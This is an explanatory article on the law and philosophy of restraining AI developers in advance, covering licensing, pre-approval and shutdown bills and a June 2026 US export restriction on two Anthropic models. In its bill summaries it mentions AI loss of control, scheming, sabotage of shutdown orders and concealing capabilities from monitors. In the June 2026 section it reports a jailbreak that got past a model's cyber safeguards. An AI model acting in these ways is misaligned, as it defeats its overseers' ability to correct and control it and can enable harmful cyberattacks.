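# Restraining AI developers before any wrong is done: licensing, pre-approval and shutdown powers

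## What does it mean to restrain AI developers before they have done wrong?

Preventive restraint of artificial intelligence (AI) developers is the use of state power to stop a company from training, releasing or running an AI model before that model has harmed anyone. A government can require a licence, without which the company may not do the work at all. It can require pre-approval, which bars the company from training or releasing a particular model until an authority has cleared it. It can also hold a shutdown power, the legal authority to order a developer to restrict, suspend or switch off a model already running. Legislators proposed such powers in bills in 2026, and in June of that year the United States government restricted two AI models.

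Legal philosophers have long asked when the state may restrain people because of what might happen. They have usually considered suspected criminals, publishers, and people who own or prepare dangerous things. AI companies are a new kind of case, and the old arguments only partly apply to them.

### Before the harm and after it

Lawyers call law that applies after a harm *ex post*, and law that applies before it *ex ante*. Road traffic law contains both. When a driver knocks down a cyclist, a prosecutor may charge the driver with a crime, and the cyclist may sue for damages. Punishment and damages both require an event, and a court can examine what happened and who was at fault.

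But long before any collision, the same driver had to pass a test and get a licence. In Europe, the manufacturer had to get official approval for that type of car before selling it. An inspector who finds failing brakes can order the car off the road. These are everyday versions of licensing, pre-approval and shutdown orders, and none of them depends on anyone having been hurt.

Ex ante rules rely on prediction. A driving examiner who fails a learner predicts that the learner would drive badly, but does not accuse the learner of wrongdoing. Some predictions are wrong. A false positive is a person or model that officials judge dangerous but that would have caused no harm. False positives are hard to detect. A learner who fails the test, for example, stays off the road, so nobody finds out how he would have driven.

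Punishment and prevention differ more in timing than in purpose, because punishment prevents harm too. Steiker (1998), in *The Limits of the Preventive State*, pointed out that a prison sentence keeps the offender away from the public while it lasts and deters both him and others. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer goes further, arguing that criminal law and preventive justice differ only in degree, in the procedures officials follow and the standard of proof they must meet. He doubts that acting in advance would be clearly worse if the state could be as certain of a future crime as it must be of a past one to convict.

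Ex ante rules depend on punishment too. Someone who drives without a licence commits an offence even if the journey ends safely. Likewise, the state could punish a company for training a model without a legally required licence, even if the model hurt nobody. So "before they have done wrong" has to mean before the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. Part of the dispute is whether it is wrong in itself to ignore such a rule, or to build a dangerous model where no rule forbids it.

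### Which developers, and which harms

The restraints are aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well on its training data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company ordered to shut down a model can therefore switch it off on its own servers, but it cannot switch off copies that others have already downloaded or stolen.

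*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed case for regulating these companies. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers, though not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim. They defined frontier models as highly capable general models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do.

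A regulator needs a way to tell in advance which models to look at. The usual proposal is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The threshold is a proxy for danger, much as a minimum driving age is a proxy for maturity. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a very large amount of computation as an initial filter. Because better data or algorithms can yield a leading model with less computation, they wanted the scope refined over time. They also conceded that their own definition was not precise enough to serve as a legal one.

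Restraining AI developers in advance is meant to prevent two kinds of harm. The first is misuse by people other than the developer. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives examples including a model that lets a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, and a model that produces disinformation tailored to each reader. The second is loss of control, where a model evades human direction through deception or concealment. This can happen even if neither the developer nor any user intends harm.

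Anderljung and colleagues argued that three features of the technology make both harms hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and capabilities spread quickly, which lets people get round the developer's safeguards. They concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough and listed stronger options, including a supervisory authority with power to penalise non-compliance and a licence for releasing, and perhaps for developing, frontier models. They treated licensing as one possibility among several and warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly.

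### Blackstone on prevention and on the press

The legal scholar Tamara Tulich credits the phrase "preventive justice" to the English jurist William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* appeared between 1765 and 1769. In chapter 18 of Book IV, on the means of preventing offences, Blackstone ranked preventive justice above punishing justice on grounds of reason, humanity and sound policy.

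He had something fairly mild in mind. A magistrate who had good grounds to suspect that someone would misbehave could make that person pledge to keep the peace, backed by money and by others who would vouch for him. The suspect stayed free and lost the money only if he broke the pledge. The practice survives in English law as "binding over", which a *Book review* of Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner's *Preventive Justice* (2014) lists with possession offences among the long-standing examples of the preventive impulse in English criminal law.

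In chapter 11 of the same book, Blackstone seems to take the opposite view. He was discussing libels, which then included blasphemous, immoral, treasonable and seditious writing. He accepted that writers could face criminal charges after publication, and be punished with fines and even corporal punishment. But he held that the liberty of the press "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications" (reprinted in *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel*). He opposed licensing the press for the same reason, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *William Blackstone* notes.

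Blackstone, who gave preventive justice its name, also wrote one of the classic statements against restraint in advance. The two chapters can be reconciled, because the magistrate's bond left the suspect free to act and made him forfeit money if he misbehaved, whereas a press licenser could keep a book from appearing at all. Blackstone also thought free publication, unlike breaches of the peace, essential to a free state. A licence for AI models responds to suspected danger, as the bond did, but it can also stop the activity altogether, as a press licenser could.

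Modern writers use "preventive justice" more broadly. Hulme's thesis on British terrorism law, *Preventive Justice* (2018), adopts Ashworth, Zedner and Patrick Tomlin's definition of it as the use of criminal law, or similar tools, to prevent or reduce the risk of future harm. Their examples are making ordinarily harmless conduct a crime so that the authorities can step in early, incapacitating people suspected of future wrongdoing, and lengthening an offender's sentence because of what he is expected to do next. Hulme adds that in practice prevention also works through civil law, regulation, border control and the security services. In that wide sense, preventive justice is any use of state coercion to stop a future harm rather than to punish or repair a past one. It includes licences and shutdown orders for AI.

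Tulich doubts that such a wide range of practices forms a single project, and notes that since the attacks of 11 September 2001 the literature has owed much of its prominence to anti-terror laws and, to a lesser extent, laws on sex offenders. Principles that scholars developed for those settings may need adjusting before they can apply to a software company.

Few of these scholars reject prevention outright. UKRI's *Preventive Justice*, the public summary of an Oxford research project, says there are good reasons for coercion that protects the public, since the police can intervene and the courts can incapacitate dangerous people before harm occurs. It also warns that the state may outlaw otherwise lawful conduct, intervene too early, and reduce individual liberty.

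American law shows why those risks get less attention than they might. Steiker contrasts the state as punisher with the state as preventer. The framers of the US Constitution knew the dangers of punishment well and wrote detailed protections against them, such as jury trial and the ban on cruel and unusual punishments. Modern police forces, prisons, mental hospitals and homes for young offenders came in the nineteenth century, and mostly only the Constitution's general clauses apply to their preventive work. Steiker argues that courts and commentators are too quick to assume a measure raises no problem once they have decided it is not really punishment. Refusing an AI licence is not punishment in any ordinary sense, so her account suggests it would get less scrutiny than punishment does.

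### Detention, censorship and crimes without victims

Philosophers and lawyers have thought hardest about restraint in advance in three settings, and each comes with its own worry.

Preventive detention means confining a person for what others expect him to do, rather than as punishment for a crime. Courts do this when they jail a defendant before trial because he seems dangerous, and some American states confine sex offenders indefinitely after their prison terms end. The worry is that the state treats a responsible person as though he had already chosen to do wrong. The philosopher Antony Duff argues that members of a liberal democracy owe one another a broad presumption of innocence, a form of trust, even at some risk to themselves. Walen (2013), in a review of the essay collection *Prevention and the Limits of the Criminal Law*, largely agrees, holding that people who can answer for their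 choices are owed the presumption that they will choose rightly until a court convicts them of having done otherwise. Zedner (2010), in *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, raised a separate objection, that to punish people before any offence, the state must either make very questionable assumptions about its power to predict or claim that it may justly punish potential wrongdoers.

Prior restraint is an official ban or permission requirement that stops expression before publication. The classic example is the press licenser Blackstone described, and the worry is that one official decides in advance what everyone else may read. The concept is relevant to AI if a model, or its weights file, counts as expression.

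Precautionary criminalisation makes conduct a crime because it creates or may lead to risk, whether or not harm follows. A drunk driver who gets home without incident, for example, is still guilty. Terrorism law can apply much longer before any harm. Hulme's example is a section of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 under which a person who possesses money or other property commits a crime if they intend it to be used for terrorism or have reasonable cause to suspect that it may be. The crime does not require an attack or even an attempt. Critics worry that the state brands people as criminals when they have hurt nobody and might never have done so. A law that punished building a dangerous AI model, whether or not the model did damage, would be precautionary criminalisation.

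### How AI developers differ from the usual cases

The developer being restrained is usually a company. Duff and Walen base their arguments on the respect owed to a person who can choose, and it is not obvious that a corporation is owed that respect in its own right. Its engineers, owners and customers are, but restraining the company affects each of them less directly than imprisonment affects a prisoner. The objection from respect may therefore be much weaker for companies, but it still matters because individuals and small groups can also train or release models.

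A developer refused a licence loses a permission, whereas a detainee loses bodily freedom. Mayson (2015), in *Collateral Consequences and the Preventive State*, examined a closer parallel, the collateral consequences of a criminal conviction. These are legal disabilities such as a bar on holding certain jobs or licences. Mayson argued that courts should treat most of them as regulation of predicted risk rather than punishment, and should develop constraints suited to such regulation. Her position is useful for AI because it distinguishes losing a licence from imprisonment while still limiting the state's power to withdraw licences.

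The difference between withholding permission and taking away liberty can also narrow. Hulme follows the legal scholar Peter Ramsay in classing breach of a preventive order as a purely preventive crime. If legislators back a shutdown order with criminal penalties, an executive who defies it may go to prison for the defiance alone.

Perhaps the largest difference between detaining a suspect and restraining an AI developer is the source of the feared harm. A judge who detains a suspect fears what that suspect will do, whereas harm from AI may come from a stranger who misuses the model, or from the model itself. This supports licensing in one respect, because an official can withhold approval without thinking the developer wicked, so the developer can hardly complain of being presumed a wrongdoer. Duff's trust between fellow citizens also doesn't obviously extend to a trained model. But the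 difference also weakens the case for licensing, because the state would be restraining one party for what somebody else might freely choose to do, and criminal law ordinarily holds the person who makes that choice responsible.

These differences do not all favour the same side, so analogy with the older debates cannot settle the matter alone. The remaining question is when, if ever, the state may forbid a developer to train, release or run a model because of a harm that the developer does not intend and that might never happen.

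## What powers to license, approve or shut down AI models exist or are proposed?

Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to tell a company to withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the European market, and it can fine the company for refusing. The United States has no statute written for that purpose. Four proposals introduced in Congress between September 2025 and September 2026 would fill some or all of that gap, but none had become law by late November 2026.

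These powers differ most in what triggers them. A rule may apply because of a model's size (the amount of computation used to train it), because a test or other evidence suggests that the model is dangerous, or because something has already gone wrong. An official acting on size alone knows almost nothing about the particular model. Most designs combine triggers, using size to determine which companies the regulator oversees and a test or an incident to determine whether it can stop them.

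Licensing and shutdown powers also differ in who bears the burden of proof. A licence applicant has to persuade the regulator and is refused if the evidence is inconclusive, whereas a government that orders a shutdown usually has to justify the order, and the model keeps running if the government cannot.

### Early designs, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy a frontier model from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence works like drug approval, in which the company makes the product, tests it and then asks to sell it. A development licence comes before the main training. The argument for requiring it is that a finished model can do damage even if it never goes on sale, because thieves can steal the weights, staff can misuse it, or it can evade control inside the company. But officials have no model to test at that stage, so they can only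 judge the applicant's security and its handling of risk.

In *Certified Safe* (2024), Cole Salvador proposed approval regulation for only the largest AI projects. Under approval regulation, a firm may not market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments. American authorities regulate new drugs and aircraft this way. Salvador's scheme would require approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. He acknowledged several difficulties, including firms deploying without approval, uncertainty over what standard a model should have to meet before release, and the unreliability of experiments on models.

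California came closer to enacting a law. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to carry out a full shutdown. The developer would have controlled that shutdown and would not have needed official permission. It would have had to decide whether release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. If it decided badly, the state's Attorney General could have sued, but would have had to prove the case in court. Where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

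Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His first objection is a fair criticism of using size as a proxy for danger, though it supports adding other tests more than leaving large models unregulated. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but has no shutdown requirement.

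### Powers triggered by size

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and supply the materials the department asked for, and could not deploy a covered system while out of compliance. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

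The department would look for what the bill calls adverse AI incidents, which, in Congress Docket's summary, include loss of control, scheming by the model, threats to critical infrastructure and significant erosion of civil liberties or markets. The bill would not create a licensing system, because a developer would meet its obligation by submitting to testing, and a bad result would not by itself keep the model off the market. The results would help Congress and federal agencies decide what to do next, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to BillTrack50.

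Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). The bill would impose a pause, a permanent ban and a licensing system, each triggered by a different condition.

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a House bill that would pause work on AI systems based on size alone. The threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in S. 2938, and would be adjusted annually. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train further) a system above the threshold, or deploy one not yet released. The length of the pause would therefore depend on appointments and rule-writing, not on findings about any particular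 model. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to Cappelletti's Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, reports that they would also need authorisation to develop or distribute these systems, and that the department could order dangerous ones disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. No other bill in this group combines a licence, pre-approval and a shutdown power.

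The permanent ban depends on what a system can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The ban would therefore cover some systems that do not yet have the forbidden ability. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts. Somebody would have to decide how broad the range of tasks must be, a difficulty that TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* also raises. Companies that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and some individuals up to 20 years in prison. The summary gives no standard of proof or route of appeal.

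### Powers triggered by evidence of danger

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the Union, though the company can contest this. A company whose model carries systemic risk does not need permission to release it, but has extra duties, including evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft.

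Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, and by the autumn it had used that article to question more than 30 AI companies, the news site Forkast reported. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself. Article 93 lets it call on the provider to reduce a model's risks if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also call on the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although withdrawal is harsher than risk reduction, the article's wording doesn't apply the "serious and substantiated concern" test to it, only the general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

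Before acting, the Commission may open a structured dialogue in which the company can offer binding commitments instead. If a company refuses a measure, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before it imposes a fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

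In the United States, the closest counterpart is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill (H.R. 9925) from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Most of it concerns disclosure and audits. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether its safeguards are good enough. The government would license these verifiers but not the developers.

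The bill does require registration, which resembles licensing. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without keeping a current disclosure statement on file and paying a fee. Unlike with a licence, officials would have no grounds for rejecting a truthful statement, which contains names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, a small sum for companies of this size.

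Section 8, by contrast, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It lists the ways this could happen, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The Secretary could act before any harm occurred, even against a model that nobody outside the company had used. The revenue thresholds do not apply to this power, so a small developer that trained one frontier model would be covered.

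The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which requires the risk, rather than the harm, to be imminent. On a literal reading, a model that creates a foreseeable and material danger today would qualify even if any disaster were years away. A court might well read the phrase more narrowly.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination and without a technical assessment. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both by explaining in writing why the danger could not wait. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose, with a decision due within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a standard the bill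 does not define. Meanwhile, no court could review the order except on constitutional grounds. Provisional orders would lapse after 45 days at most, so a company could lose the use of a model for six weeks before an independent judge looked at the evidence.

A final order would require a written finding that states its factual basis. If the Secretary had published methods for judging such risks, the Secretary would have to apply them to the model in the finding. Verifiers would also supply evidence, since they would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the Secretary within 72 hours. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. A developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.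 Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would affect measures such as the export-control order of June 2026 if officials defended them on that ground.

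### Powers triggered by an incident

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would cover a system only if its training computation would cost over $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Academic, personal and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

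Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users and shut it down entirely. They would have to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. If the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determined that such an incident had occurred, the department could order a proportionate response. According to Anadolu Agency, the response might begin with limits on access or computing power and only later become a shutdown. The company would carry out the order on its own servers.

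The bill's power to respond to incidents can be used before any harm occurs, because only one kind of incident requires harm. That kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. The others are sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment of a capability or action from monitors, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal neither its developer nor its operator intended. Quite minor misbehaviour could fit that last description, and the main protection against overreaction is the rule that orders must be proportionate. The power can be used only after the model has done something, which the other American proposals do not require.

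The event has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, and without the exemption developers might avoid tests that expose dangerous behaviour. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that, with this exemption, the bill could fail to cover the breach that prompted it, at the AI platform Hugging Face, because that breach began inside an OpenAI evaluation.

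The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force while it waited. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and a failure to reply would count as a refusal. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, could review the order if the company petitioned within 60 days. The bill sets no standard of proof for finding that an incident occurred, so on that point it protects the company less than the FRONTIER Act's emergency power does, but it gives the company access to a court sooner. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general duties and $20 million a day for breaking an emergency order, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The bill has no prison terms.

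### Why a shutdown order cannot recall published weights

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but not the copies that other people have downloaded, and those people can alter and share their copies. Taking down the download page only stops new downloads from that page.

Shutdown bills have followed this practical limit. SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown covered only models and derivatives the developer controlled. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that earn large sums by offering a model as a service, so a company that only gave its weights away would probably fall outside it. Homeland Security would have to consider how developers make weights available when it updated the bill's definitions each year.

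The FRONTIER Act would reach further, because its emergency orders would also cover models made by altering the original's weights and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The orders would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and other people who know of the order and act "in concert or participation" with them. Someone who downloaded the weights months earlier and now runs them alone does not clearly belong to any of these groups. It is harder to say whether an order would bind a website that kept distributing the file after officials had told it of the order.

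Congress could instead ban people from holding a dangerous model. The superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would do so, since it covers acquiring and distributing such systems as well as building them, according to Tom's Guide. Officials would then have to find every holder, including those in countries where American orders have no force. The EU's power to recall a model faces the same obstacle, because a customer who returned the file could still keep a copy.

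If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a single order to that company can therefore contain the model only before publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing weights could count as a substantial modification that requires a new risk report. The developer would have to publish the report before or at the moment of release, but nobody would have to approve it. A pre-approval rule such as Salvador's second gate would guarantee an official review before release. This reason for pre-approval is much weaker for models a company keeps on its own servers.

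### Where the bills stood after the November 2026 elections

Bills that Congress has not passed before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won the House in the November elections, and Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that they won the Senate too.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the best-placed sponsor, Lieu. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking House post, on 18 November. He wants the bill passed before the term ends, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. It has Republican and Democratic supporters, and PolicyRisk lists new cosponsors up to 5 October.

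The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan, one of its sponsors, published an outline of a version that would let states go further than federal law. A week later no bill text had followed, and it was unclear whether Obernolte, another sponsor, would support that version.

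Both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill are in committee, and Sanders has said he will bring it back in January. S. 2938 has the least momentum, with no action listed on BillTrack50 since its referral to committee in September 2025. To enact these bills, a Democratic Congress would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and his Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing before release, as The Standard notes.

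### The laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | Who is covered | Trigger | Who decides | Burden of proof | Penalties | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Size for safety duties; unreasonable risk of critical harm for the ban on release | The developer, then a court | Attorney General | Up to 10% of training computation cost; 30% for repeats | Ordinary courts |
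| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Size for extra duties; evidence of risk for intervention | European Commission | Commission; the provider must rebut the size presumption | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | EU courts |
| S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal (in committee) | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | Size alone, for compulsory testing | Secretary of Energy | No finding of danger needed | At least $1 million a day | No special procedure |
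| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, Sanders and Casar (in committee) | Anyone developing systems above 10^25 operations | Size for the pause; capability for the ban; official review for later approvals | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | None for the pause; the applicant for approvals | Loss of authorisation, forfeiture, prison | None in the sponsors' summary |
| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act (in committee) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties for richer companies | Size for disclosure and audits; a finding of imminent catastrophic risk for suspension | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary, by "adequate evidence" | Up to $10 million a day for breaking an order; prison if wilful | Hearing within the department, then district court |
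| H.R. 9917, AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Companies with systems above $100 million in training computation and $500 million in yearly revenue from them | An incident outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary must find that an incident occurred; no standard set | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for breaking an order | Reconsideration, then the D.C. Circuit |

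## What happened when the US government restricted two AI models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, not to let any foreign national use its two newest models without a government licence. Anthropic had released them three days earlier. It could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everybody. The department withdrew the order on 30 June.

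Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the restrictions the first known use of American export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. The US had no statute for shutting down AI models, so officials relied on export law, which normally covers foreign sales of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

### The voluntary scheme of 2 June

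Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order was a scaled-back version of a draft he had been due to sign on 21 May, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing from the Washington lobbying firm BGR. He rejected that draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

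The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. They would also devise a classified test of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The Director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer that chose to take part could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

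Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models. Many people read this as a decision against compulsion, which it was politically, but its only legal effect is that this part of the order creates no licensing power. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law, so the Commerce Department's export powers were as strong on 3 June as they had been on 1 June.

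### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The company gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack.

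On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for compulsory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that testing showed to be too dangerous.

By then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to a Politico report summarised in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. In a call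 on the Friday, Amodei defended the safeguards and argued that such a narrow bypass was less dangerous than a broad one.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to export or transfer either model to any country, or to any foreign person "wherever located", including its own foreign employees. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), which reprints Bloomberg's account, reports that Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but gave no reason for the restriction. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them.

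### How an "is informed" letter works

A federal agency that wants to impose a new duty on companies usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then issue a final version. But under the Export Administration Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports because of a specified risk. The requirement takes effect at once. BIS doesn't need to consult the public because the general rule already exists, and BIS is only telling one company that the rule applies to it.

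The letters are private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of computer chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually naming specific buyers. Public restrictions often follow. The Anthropic letter was of the same type but covered every foreign national in the world.

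Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their approval to send an "is informed" letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed to a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review and said that the law required none. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply equally to all.

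The order was effectively a shutdown, though legally it was a licence requirement. Anthropic was already serving the public, but the letter put the burden of proof on the company, as if it were applying for permission to start.

### Two accounts of the flaw

Sacks gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts. He said a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that made a cyber weapon usable. In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused, putting a consumer product ahead of safety. The government then imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort, according to Sacks.

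Other officials have said much the same. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Jassy, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce. If the officials were right about the danger, they had good reason to hurry, because anyone in the world could use the model that evening and the company had declined to act.

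Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaw as narrow. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, previously known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also said government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying this standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

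After reading Amazon's report, Anthropic ran the same tests on other models. It says several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too.

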